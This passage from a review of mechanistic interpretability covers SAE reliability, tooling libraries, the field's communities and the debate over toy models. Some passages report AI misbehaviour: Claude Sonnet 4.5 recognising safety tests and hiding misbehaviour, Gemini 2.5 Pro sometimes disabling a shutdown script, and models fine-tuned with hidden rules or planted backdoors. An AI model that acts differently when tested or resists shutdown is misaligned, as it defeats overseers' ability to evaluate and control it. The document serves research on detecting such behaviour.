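| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

In the two Gemma 2 models, the most important features were the most likely to recur. The dominant direction is weaker in those models, which fits the explanation. Pythia-70M did not show the reversal either: the recurrence rate was 47.5% for the top 50 features and 47.0% overall. The reversal also disappeared in the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the dominant direction accounts for only 11% of the variance.

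The difference mattered in a grammar test, where Delisle and Tan chose five of the top 50 features and tried to use them to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". With the original ranking, this never worked on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. After they dropped the features aligned with the dominant direction, it worked 9.0% of the time on GPT-2, 31.9% on Pythia-1.4B and 4.2% on Qwen. On Gemma 2 2B, it worked about 64% of the time with either ranking.

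Many of the best-known tests of SAEs used Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope, including AxBench, DeepMind's study of harmful requests and the main experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues. Someone who worked only with Gemma Scope would probably not have noticed this problem, and might wrongly assume that highly ranked features are just as dependable in GPT-2 or Pythia. This is an inference that Delisle and Tan did not test. They trained their own SAEs for the seed comparisons, and could not have used Gemma Scope because every SAE in it started from the same seed, as DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose. By the same reasoning, the problem probably doesn't explain why SAEs lost to simple baselines on Gemma 2.

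Delisle and Tan measured the ratio of the error outside the dominant direction to the reported error in public SAEs. The typical ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, so their reported scores are close to accurate. But it was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, a newer suite from the same developer as Gemma Scope that covers the Gemma 3 models.

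## Software for looking inside models, and how it steers the choice of model

Gemma 2 probably became a common choice for testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) partly because several free libraries let researchers load the model, its SAEs and tools for changing its activations with a few lines of code. Many of the studies described so far, including Nanda's re-analysis of Othello-GPT, the work on modular addition and the automatic circuit finder ACDC, used one of these libraries, TransformerLens. Nanda wrote it after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team because he had found plenty of free software for using and training language models but very little for studying their internals. It was inspired by Garcon, the tool Anthropic used.

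### One experiment, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much GPT-2 small relies on head 9.9, one of the name movers, when it completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". In TransformerLens, the experiment goes like this:

1. Load GPT-2 small by name.
2. Run the model on the prompt with a command that returns both the scores for the next token and a stored copy of the activations. Subtract the score for "John" from the score for "Mary".
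3. Run the model on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and store those activations too.
4. Write a short function that replaces the output of head 9.9, which is 64 numbers at each token, with its output on the second sentence.
5. Run the model on the original prompt again with this function attached, and recalculate the gap between "Mary" and "John".

If the gap falls from 3.5 points to 2.5, the replacement reduced the lead of "Mary" by 1 point. The head may normally contribute more than that, because the backup name movers can make up part of the loss.

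The function in step 4 is a hook, a piece of code that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen point in its computation. It receives the activation at that point and can record it or return a different one. PyTorch, the framework that most of these models run in, has its own hooks, but the names of the parts they attach to vary between models. For example, the layers are under "transformer.h" in GPT-2 and under "model.layers" in Llama (Dumas, 2025, *nnterp*). TransformerLens puts a hook point with a standard name on each important activation, so code written for one model needs few changes to run on another.

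In the early *Transformer Lens* documentation, Nanda wrote that he wanted to keep the gap between having an idea and seeing the result as small as possible, so that research would "feel like play". If a result is surprising, the researcher can try another attention head a few seconds later. This works best with models that run quickly on cheap hardware, so the design aim favours small models. Nanda saw being able to work with small models as an attraction of the field, since one running in an online notebook was enough for many important problems.

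### How loading a model changed its internals

Until version 3.0, TransformerLens copied a model's weights into its own standard transformer instead of running the model's original code. By default, it also rewrote the weights into a form that is easier to analyse.

One of these steps deals with layer normalisation, the rescaling applied each time a component reads the residual stream. The model subtracts the mean of the values it reads, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each one by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. The scales and offsets stay fixed after training, so the library can build them into the weights of the component that reads the result. The library's notes, *further comments*, give the full derivation.

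For example, suppose the stream holds (5, 1). Subtracting the mean gives (2, −2), and dividing by the typical size gives (1, −1). With scales of (3, 2) and offsets of (1, 0), this becomes (4, −2), and a neuron with weights (2, 1) receives 4 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 6. The library folds in the normalisation by multiplying the neuron's weights by the scales, which gives (6, 2), and adding a constant of 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2. Applying the new weights and constant directly to (1, −1) gives the same result, 6 − 2 + 2 = 6.

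| Step | What changes inside the model | Why the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fold layer normalisation | The weights that read from the stream, and the numbers they multiply | The same operations happen, but in fewer steps |
| Centre the weights that write to the stream | The stream itself, for example from (5, 1) to (2, −2) | Every component subtracts the mean before reading |
| Centre the output weights | All next-token scores, which shift by the same amount | Probabilities depend only on the differences between scores |
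| Fold value biases | The constant part of each head's output, which moves to the layer as a whole | A head's attention weights sum to 1, so this part never varies |

The model's probabilities stay the same, apart from rounding errors. Centring the stream is safe only if every component subtracts the mean, which is not the case in Llama, for example.

The changes can still affect an experiment. Suppose the head that outputs 10 on every prompt gets that 10 from its value bias. In the original model, setting the head's output to zero removes the 10 and may cause a large error. After folding, the 10 belongs to the layer and the head's own output is already zero, so the same experiment changes nothing. Two researchers using different versions of the same network could therefore disagree about whether the head matters. Replacing the head's output with its average instead gives the same result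 in both versions.

According to the documentation page *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, researchers need the rewritten weights to divide a next-token score correctly among the components that produced it, and the original weights to check that the scores match those of the original model.

### Errors that gave no warning

Rounding matters more in mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token to only a few of their MLP blocks, and a tiny difference can change which blocks those are. For Mixtral at reduced precision, the documentation page *Special Cases* gives a typical score error of about 0.002. That is negligible next to a gap of 3.5 points, but it could matter when studying very small effects.

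Combining rewritten weights with an SAE trained on the original model is a more serious risk, because the SAE then receives activations unlike those it was trained on. The documentation for SAELens, a library for training and using SAEs, therefore recommends loading models without the rewriting.

In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) ran into this problem with an SAE from Gemma Scope while studying why language models ask for clarification when a request is already clear. A reconstruction error of 8.65 looked far too high, and they found that their software had changed the values in the residual stream. Correcting this lowered the error only to 8.58, because their test prompts came in nearly identical pairs, which had made the error measure unreliable. They did not measure how much the mismatch had affected their later analysis.

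In the same project, a faulty conversion of OLMo-3 left one of the attention weights unfilled, so the model produced exactly the same activations at the last token for different prompts. Zavattari and colleagues found the fault with a simple test that compares activations across prompts. Without this test, they would have trained probes on meaningless numbers. They at first excluded OLMo-3 from the study, but later loaded it with software that runs the original code, and it became one of their five main models.

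Hardware can change results too. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, the same code gave different scores on another graphics processor. For *The Anxiety of Influence*, Peter Balogh (2026) used TransformerLens to study attention heads in GPT-2 and Pythia. He ran every experiment on a CPU and validated the results independently to rule out such errors. An unnoticed hardware fault might explain outliers such as the 57% accuracy in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, but that is only a guess.

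### Running the original code instead

*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) calls any difference between the library's copy and the original model "a latent source of bugs". Larson became the library's main maintainer in February 2026 and released version 3.0 in April. Its new loader keeps the code from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, and adds an adapter that gives the model's parts their standard names. It leaves the weights unchanged unless the user asks for them to be rewritten as before. Anyone who repeats an older study with the new loader needs to request that rewriting, or many activations will differ from the published ones.

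Running a model's original code avoids the errors that come from copying it, but experiments can break when that code changes. Dumas reports that a change in version 4.54 of Hugging Face's software caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. The layers of Llama and Qwen models had previously returned their activations inside a container, but now returned the activations alone. Code written to take the first item in the container could then get the activations for the first prompt in a batch instead of the whole batch.

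Dumas's own library, nnterp, caught the problem on the first day because it runs tests whenever someone loads a model. The tests check, for example, that activations have the expected shape, that attention weights sum to 1 and that an intervention changes the output. Dumas calls these sanity checks that can still miss subtle bugs.

### Larger models and other kinds of intervention

nnterp is a thin layer on top of NNsight, which ran models' original code well before TransformerLens did. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, demonstrate it with three neurons in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Given "The truth is the", the model continues with "lie" instead of "truth" when a researcher sets those neurons to 10. This intervention takes six lines of code with ordinary PyTorch hooks and three with NNsight.

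The main advantage of NNsight is that researchers can write an experiment on one computer and run it on another. NNsight records their instructions as a graph of operations, which it can insert into the model's own computation. With one extra setting, it sends the graph to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that keeps large models loaded. NDIF runs the experiment and returns only the results the researcher asked to save.

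NDIF lets researchers study models that few universities could run themselves. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, so it has to run on several machines. Many researchers can share one copy of a model such as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 without writing code to split it across machines. But they can study only the models that NDIF hosts.

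*pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the interventions themselves. Users describe an intervention in a configuration and can share the altered model. The intervention can also have trainable parameters, so the library can search for a direction that has a desired effect. This helps researchers find where a model stores a variable, but this kind of search is also at issue in the dispute over interpretability illusions, in which Wu and Geiger defended such methods.

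SAELens works most closely with TransformerLens, but its SAEs also accept activations from Hugging Face models or NNsight. Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up a feature without writing code, read the texts that activate it most and see a description written by a language model. Zavattari and colleagues used these descriptions only "as color rather than evidence", which seems wise given how poorly the descriptions performed in AxBench.

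### Anthropic's circuit tracing on open models

In 2025 Anthropic researchers published a method for tracing how features combine to produce an answer, and results from the company's own models, whose weights are not public. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a free version of the method for open models. Two of its four creators had worked on the original method.

The program connects features from transcoders like those in the Gemma Scope suites. When the attention weights and normalisation are held fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features and from the words of the prompt. If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 3 and its connection to an "Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to the "Austin" feature's input. These contributions form a graph from the prompt to the predicted token, which also includes error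 terms for whatever the transcoders failed to predict.

Anthropic had found that its models named the capital of the state containing Dallas in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Hanna and colleagues found "Texas" features in the graph for Gemma 2 2B too. To test their role, they multiplied these features' strengths by −4 and set "California" features, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, to 10 times their original strengths. The model's top answer changed from Austin (44% probability) to Sacramento (30%).

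This is good evidence that the features can determine which state's capital the model names. But the changes were very large and probably pushed the activations well outside their normal range, so the test does not show how much the model relies on these features in ordinary use.

The method also holds the attention weights fixed, so the graph cannot show why a head attended to "Dallas". This would be a serious gap in a task like indirect object identification, where much of the computation determines which name to attend to.

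### How tools narrow the choice of model

circuit-tracer needs a transcoder for every MLP layer, so the choice of model depends on who has already trained them. It also depends on the user's hardware. At the library's release in 2025, the ready-made options were:

| What the user has | Models available for circuit tracing |
|---|---|
| A web browser, through Neuronpedia | Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B |
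| A free Google Colab notebook | Gemma 2 2B |
| A GPU with 15 to 40 gigabytes of memory | The same two, Llama 3.2 1B and other Qwen3 models up to 14B |

Some researchers say that the available software influenced their choice of model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make decisions by hidden rules, such as approving a request only if logging is off. They chose this model because it allows quick experiments and works with Gemma Scope and circuit-tracer. They tested whether interpretability tools help an AI agent predict a model's decisions after seeing ten examples.

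When the models gave no explanation of their decisions or a misleading one, gradient-based methods raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The gradient methods need only a model's weights, so they would have worked with almost any open model. The tools that influenced the choice of Gemma were among those that gave no reliable benefit. This may be partly because the dictionaries came from the model before fine-tuning and so may have lacked features for the hidden rules.

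Zavattari and colleagues studied five families of models but used an SAE only on Gemma 2, noting that "Gemma conveniently has one". They used it to test whether an SAE could separate a model's decision to ask a question from its general style of asking questions. In Gemma 2, the directions for these two properties had a similarity of about 0.5, and the SAE features overlapped as well. But the two properties were unusually hard to separate in Gemma 2. The similarity was only about 0.1 in Qwen2.5 and OLMo-3, so the SAE result may not apply to them.

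Evidence from the wider field is less direct. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. More capable open models existed by then, and the team suggests that engineering difficulties partly explain why researchers didn't use them. The team had built a service to solve this problem, so it had an interest in that explanation. Researchers also have scientific reasons to prefer small models, such as Pythia's checkpoints or the earlier work on GPT-2 small.

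Loading a model has since become much less of an obstacle. An early TransformerLens demo notebook mentions more than 40 models, and the old loader's code more than 50. The library now supports over 9,000. Variety has grown less than that figure suggests, because there are about 180 models per architecture family on average, many of them presumably closely related. Larson also compares the number of architectures, which is more informative. Version 2.0 covered roughly two dozen families, and version 3.0 launched with 48 architectures.

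Support also varies in quality. At launch, the new loader could not split a model across several GPUs, which limited its use for the largest models. Larson called its support for recurrent and hybrid architectures a rough proof of concept. Researchers can now patch attention heads in thousands of models, but only a few model families have trained dictionaries for every layer with descriptions of the features.

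## Who joined the field, and what concentration on a few models cost

Free models and libraries let people with a laptop and no academic post do interpretability research, and from about 2021 many did. Most did not join the researchers who had been probing BERT. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities that studied the same kind of network for several years with little contact.

### Two communities

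The older community belonged to natural language processing (NLP), the academic field that builds software for human language. Its members published at NLP conferences and often used ideas from linguistics. The newer community called its work "mechanistic interpretability", a term Chris Olah coined while studying image networks at OpenAI. At the time, researchers usually explained an image classifier by highlighting the pixels that most affected its answer, and Olah wanted a name for tracing the computation instead. Several of the OpenAI researchers later moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021.

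Many of the people who followed them came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning. They often believed that advanced AI could threaten human survival and that understanding it would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing at all because they thought the findings could help others build dangerous systems. Many NLP researchers therefore didn't know this work existed, and the newcomers may have taken their absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

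The methods overlapped so much that Saphra and Wiegreffe classify papers by their lead authors' backgrounds. Nanda also gave no strict technical definition in his 2022 guide to the field, and wrote that mechanistic work "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. A few people worked in both groups. Martin Wattenberg, for example, co-wrote the paper on the BERT neuron with three meanings, the original Othello-GPT paper, and the follow-up with Nanda.

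### A Christmas project and other ways in

Adam Karvonen, who built the chess models, is the best-documented case of an outsider who got started with public materials. According to his CV, he had programmed industrial machine tools, finished a computer science degree in March 2023 and was working as a research engineer at the software company Galois. He did the first version of the chess study over a Christmas break.

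Karvonen (2024) writes in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* that he first considered fine-tuning a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, but dropped the idea almost immediately because of the cost. Instead he trained small models from scratch with nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's public training code, on games from the public Lichess database and from a chess engine. With four rented consumer graphics cards, a model with 50 million parameters reached a chess rating of about 1300 in a day. He took the question and the design of the probes from the two Othello papers.

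The post also shows the limits of holiday research. Karvonen wrote that he had no time to test his probes with interventions before going back to work. His code had also counted unfinished games as draws, an error he later corrected in the post. For the paper version, he added the interventions and ran 1,000 games against the chess engine Stockfish instead of 100. He also put all his code, data and models online so others could build on them.

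The 2023 paper on SAEs for Pythia also began modestly, as Logan Riggs and Hoagy Cunningham's low-budget replications of Conjecture's work. With Pythia, they could study much better language models than the tiny one they had trained themselves, and anyone who doubted the results could run the same models.

Chess has remained a popular first project. Aaron Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, a single-author paper for a 2025 workshop on small-scale research, proposes an algorithm for how such a model computes the board position. Gillin's *ChessGPT* (2026) describes a personal project to train a chess model, probe it, and then change its internal representation of the board. Gillin had finished the first two steps at the time of writing. The project aimed to demonstrate known interpretability methods, so it is closer to an exercise than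 to new research.

These cases show what was possible but not how often it happened, because people who downloaded the same models and gave up rarely wrote about it.

### Courses, mentors and money

Newcomers had research questions, a course and advice to work with, as well as model weights. Nanda's post on Othello-GPT discussed at length the questions that the model left open, so readers had both an experiment to try and a network to try it on. ARENA, a coding course, teaches beginners to write interpretability code. Common advice is to spend no more than a month on the basics, then do projects of one to five days before attempting ones that last a week or two. Nobody can train a good language model that quickly, so these projects have to start from public ones. Such advice makes the field easier to enter, but it probably also sends many beginners to the same few models.

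The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) pairs newcomers with established researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe call it a key point of entry for people from outside machine learning. Karvonen joined in April 2024, three months after his first chess post, and worked with Nanda. He then received a one-year research grant and, with more than ten collaborators, co-led SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs.

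MATS also led to one of the best-known discoveries made with public SAEs, the features that track whether Gemma 2 recognises a name. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes this as a MATS project by Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso that the team supervised. Ferrando and Obeso found the features by chance. They had both Gemma Scope and guidance from people who had helped build it.

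Funding also influenced who joined the field. By 2024, charities in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that student societies at elite universities discussed the subject over free meals.

BERT is a rough comparison. Its weights were also free, and thousands of papers followed, but large numbers of people from outside academia joined the field only after 2021, when there were also grants, mentors and widespread fear of AI risk. This suggests that the releases mainly determined what newcomers could do in their first weeks, while money and mentoring had more influence on how many came and whether they could afford to stay. Public tools also improved over the same years, so the comparison can't fully separate their effect from that of money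 and mentoring.

### The charge of rediscovery

When the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that they were presenting old ideas as new. Jacob Andreas joked that "it's that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, who wrote the survey of probing, said in 2023 that one paper had ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines.

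Some of these complaints are easy to check. Nanda's guide, for example, credited activation patching to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

Wrong credit is unfair to earlier researchers, and it does more damage to the research itself when newcomers also miss a method's known problems. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, gives an example in *EIS XIII* (2024). He noted that Anthropic's May 2024 study of SAE features in a large model left out earlier work on interpretability illusions, such as the paper on the BERT neuron, although the study's methods seemed vulnerable to the same mistake.

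The charge is only partly fair. Tracing circuits was new in computer vision, where the term "mechanistic interpretability" came from. In language, NLP researchers had already described what individual attention heads do, but the work on induction heads explained how two heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe say this excited the older community as well. They also credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular, and many NLP researchers now call their own work mechanistic. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, a review of the field, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) think the dispute eventually pushed both sides to combine their methods.

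### How concentrated is the research?

The same models keep turning up in this literature, but it is hard to say what share of it they account for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a January 2025 review by Lee Sharkey, Bilal Chughtai and many others, reports that most work has covered convolutional networks for images and text models based on BERT or GPT. The review gives no count, and "based on GPT" could cover everything from Othello-GPT to a modern chatbot. The statement therefore shows that researchers have neglected other kinds of network, but not how much they rely on GPT-2 small.

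Kowalska and Kwaśnicka counted papers in the Web of Science database, though not by model. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024, while "explainable artificial intelligence" returned 1,963 for 2024 alone. As they acknowledge, the counts for "mechanistic interpretability" are far too low because the database leaves out blogs and forums, and many relevant papers don't use the phrase.

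They also chose 11 milestones from 2020 to 2023 and listed the model behind each:

| Model studied | Milestones |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3 |
| Toy or small transformers | 3 |
| InceptionV1, an image network | 1 |
| A BERT-based model and an older recurrent network | 1 |
| Pythia | 1 |
| Othello-GPT | 1 |
| None (a theoretical framework) | 1 |

This shows which models were used to get results that two reviewers consider important, but not what share of all papers used each model. The NNsight team's survey of 184 papers is more systematic, but it groups models by their score on a knowledge test, so it shows a preference for weak models without identifying them.

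None of these figures gives the number of papers per model. Even with a good count, we could not tell how much the concentration matters because, as Trott argues, nobody has worked out what a representative sample of language models would be.

### The argument over toy problems

In 2023, Casper objected to easy tasks as much as to small models. Researchers tend to pick tasks for which a person can guess the algorithm, such as modular addition. But people use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to program, so practice on easy tasks may not prepare researchers for hard ones. Researchers also rarely explain in their papers why they chose a task, so a team could have tried several and reported only the one that worked without readers knowing.

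He did not want this research to stop. He praised the modular addition study as particularly thorough and liked the tests in the study of indirect object identification. But he thought exploratory work should make up a smaller share of the field, and that more researchers should try practical tests, such as finding a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) that someone has planted in a model.

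A larger model does not solve this problem by itself. Before Anthropic's May 2024 study came out, Casper published ten predictions about it. In *EIS XIII* he judged that three had come true, all fairly modest. One of the seven that had not was that the researchers would use SAEs to find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as other methods could. He called the study's examples "streetlight demos", after the person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there. The researchers had started from features they had found and shown what these could do. Casper wanted them to choose changes to the model first and then test whether SAEs could make them.

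One reader replied that outsiders could compare SAEs with simpler methods themselves, but could not test whether SAEs work on a model that large. Dividing the work this way is sensible, and in 2025 several groups did run such comparisons on Gemma 2. But outsiders can do their part only if a company releases something similar enough for them to test.

Academics have made similar criticisms. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, urges researchers to analyse problems that matter, not only toy problems that illustrate a method. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), including Saphra and Wiegreffe, argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that simplified tasks and small models are part of the reason interpretability has had little practical effect. Many circuit studies, for example, examine a single next token, whereas people use language models to write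 long answers.

Orgad and colleagues also blame incentives. Conferences accept new methods without evidence that anyone can use them, and reviewers may dismiss practical applications as mere engineering. At a 2025 workshop on making interpretability useful, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who marked them as not useful enough in practice, even though their authors had presumably aimed to be useful. Orgad and colleagues class the indirect object circuit and the ACDC circuit finder as work that recommends no specific action, but they call such exploration essential and consider simplified settings valuable as controlled testbeds.

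Defenders of toy problems say they let researchers try an immature method on a small network with little effort, then discard it if it later fails on larger ones. Small models also allow checks that are impossible elsewhere. A researcher can try every input to an addition network, train a hundred copies of it, or plant known features and count how many an SAE recovers. Researchers still have to test directly whether a result carries over to a larger model.

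### Carrying a direction from one model to another

In November 2026 a group at the University of Houston published a large test of this kind. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, used 11 chat models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They asked whether a direction found in one model would work in another, and tested all 110 ordered pairs. The procedure is as follows:

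1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through both models and record the residual stream at the last token.
2. Fit a linear map that predicts the second model's activations from the first model's.
3. Use labelled examples to find a direction in the first model, such as one that separates positive from negative film reviews.
4. Send the direction through the map and use it in the second model, without any labels there.

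They compared each carried direction with the one they could find in the second model itself. The measure is

recovery = (result with carried direction − result with none) / (result with own direction − result with none).

Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time unaided, 80% with its own direction and 72% with a carried one. The recovery is (72 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 80%.

The outcome depended heavily on the prompts used to fit the map:

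| What the direction does | General questions | General questions plus relevant prompts | Maths problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a model decline harmless requests | 54% | 102% | 2% |
| Picks true answers to questions that invite common mistakes (TruthfulQA) | 77% | 98% | 15% |
| Picks correct answers to science questions (ARC) | 16% | 88% | −66% |
| Detects positive reviews (accuracy; the model's own probe scores 89.5%) | 81.7% | 89.6% | 57.5% |

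A negative recovery means the carried direction did worse than using no direction. The "relevant prompts" are unlabeled examples of the kind of text the direction works on, such as reviews for the review probe. Random directions recovered at most 1% of the effect on refusals, so an arbitrary change to the activations doesn't explain the result.

The choice of prompts affects how well the map works. Suppose each model stores two numbers, and the second model stores them in reverse order, so (a, b) becomes (b, a). If a varies among the prompts but b doesn't, the map learns where a goes but nothing about b. It then turns the direction (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.6) instead of the correct (0.8, 0.6), and the cosine similarity between those two results is only 0.6.

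Armstrong and colleagues define a direction's coverage as the share of it that the prompts cover, which is 0.6 here. They proved that if two models correspond linearly on the relevant prompts, the uncovered part is the only source of systematic error in a direction carried from one to the other. In the experiments, average recovery was 99% for refusal directions with coverage of at least 0.95 and 4% for those below 0.8. This may explain why some earlier attempts to carry tools between models failed.

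Model size made little difference once the map had relevant prompts. A direction from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters worked as well in a 70-billion-parameter model as the larger model's own direction. This is encouraging for people who can only afford to study small models, and it weakens the idea that every finding about one network is specific to that network.

The paper's title overstates what these experiments support, though. Armstrong and colleagues transferred only linear directions and a linear probe, and they say that SAE features and circuits remain untested. The smallest model had 1 billion parameters, about eight times as many as GPT-2 small, and the study gives no evidence that another model has a counterpart to head 9.9. The method also requires access to the second model's activations, so outsiders can't use it on a model that is available only through a company's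 website or API. For refusals, the same few prompts were enough to find the direction directly in the second model, so transferring it saved no labelling, although the transfer is evidence that the models work alike.

### DeepMind's turn to current models

Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that AI safety researchers might one day turn away from mechanistic interpretability, and that some funding could leave with them. In late 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which had already put less effort into SAEs, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer aims to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task on today's models that should track progress on that problem, and tries the simplest methods first.

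In the main example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour on the company's existing safety tests, but this was because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that researchers could not have studied this behaviour properly a year earlier, because models were not capable enough.

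Sometimes the team studies a model's behavior without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro would sometimes disable a script that was about to shut it down, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

The team still accepts projects on toy models and GPT-2 small but holds them to a higher standard, because it is too easy to spend months on a quirk that won't generalise. Yet the same post lists the board representation in Othello-GPT as an example of the unexpected findings that interpretability is good at producing. Nanda did that work as a personal project, with no practical task in mind.

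It is unclear whether the new approach will help outsiders. The team expects it to, since simple methods need less computing power. But the main example required the activations of a model whose weights are private, and the team attributes part of the Anthropic group's success to being among the first to look inside new models. Orgad and colleagues likewise point out that safety concerns motivate much interpretability research, but the models that cause the most concern are often closed. Outsiders can instead train an open model to show a worrying behaviour and study that. DeepMind's post recommends this in some cases, but it also groups such models with GPT-2 small as artificial settings that need a stronger justification.

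### The case for continuing to reverse-engineer small models

In a comment on DeepMind's post, one critic of the change argued that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be applied, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to prove useful within ten years.

Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's paper on SAEs for GPT-2 and GPT-4, makes a more detailed case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares simple methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, and argues that researchers who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it is about to stop working.

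Gao disagrees that this kind of research lacks good measures of progress. He thinks the strictest tests are still too hard, since every existing method scores zero on them, but that researchers can work towards them through weaker ones. He supports his claim of progress by comparing the indirect object circuit, which has 26 heads with 64 channels each, with newer circuits for tasks of roughly similar difficulty that need only about half a dozen channels and neurons.

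The newer circuits come from Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, and then removed everything a task did not need. The comparison with GPT-2 small is not quite fair, because they built new models that are easier to understand instead of explaining an existing one. Gao acknowledges this but thinks the methods could probably be extended to existing models.

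He also accepts that this approach can't scale to the largest models. He plans to produce a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, the 2018 predecessor of GPT-2, and use what researchers learn from it to build an interpretable GPT-2. On this view, a small model is a step in the research, so researchers don't need to assume that its circuits recur in larger ones.

A commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal is achievable, because a large model contains more detail than any person could hold in mind. Looking only at the parts relevant to one question doesn't solve this, since something elsewhere in the network could still change the answer. Backup heads like those in GPT-2 small already make this a practical problem. The commenter still wanted most of this research to continue, partly because it seems more likely than pragmatic research to apply to future AI systems that work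 very differently.
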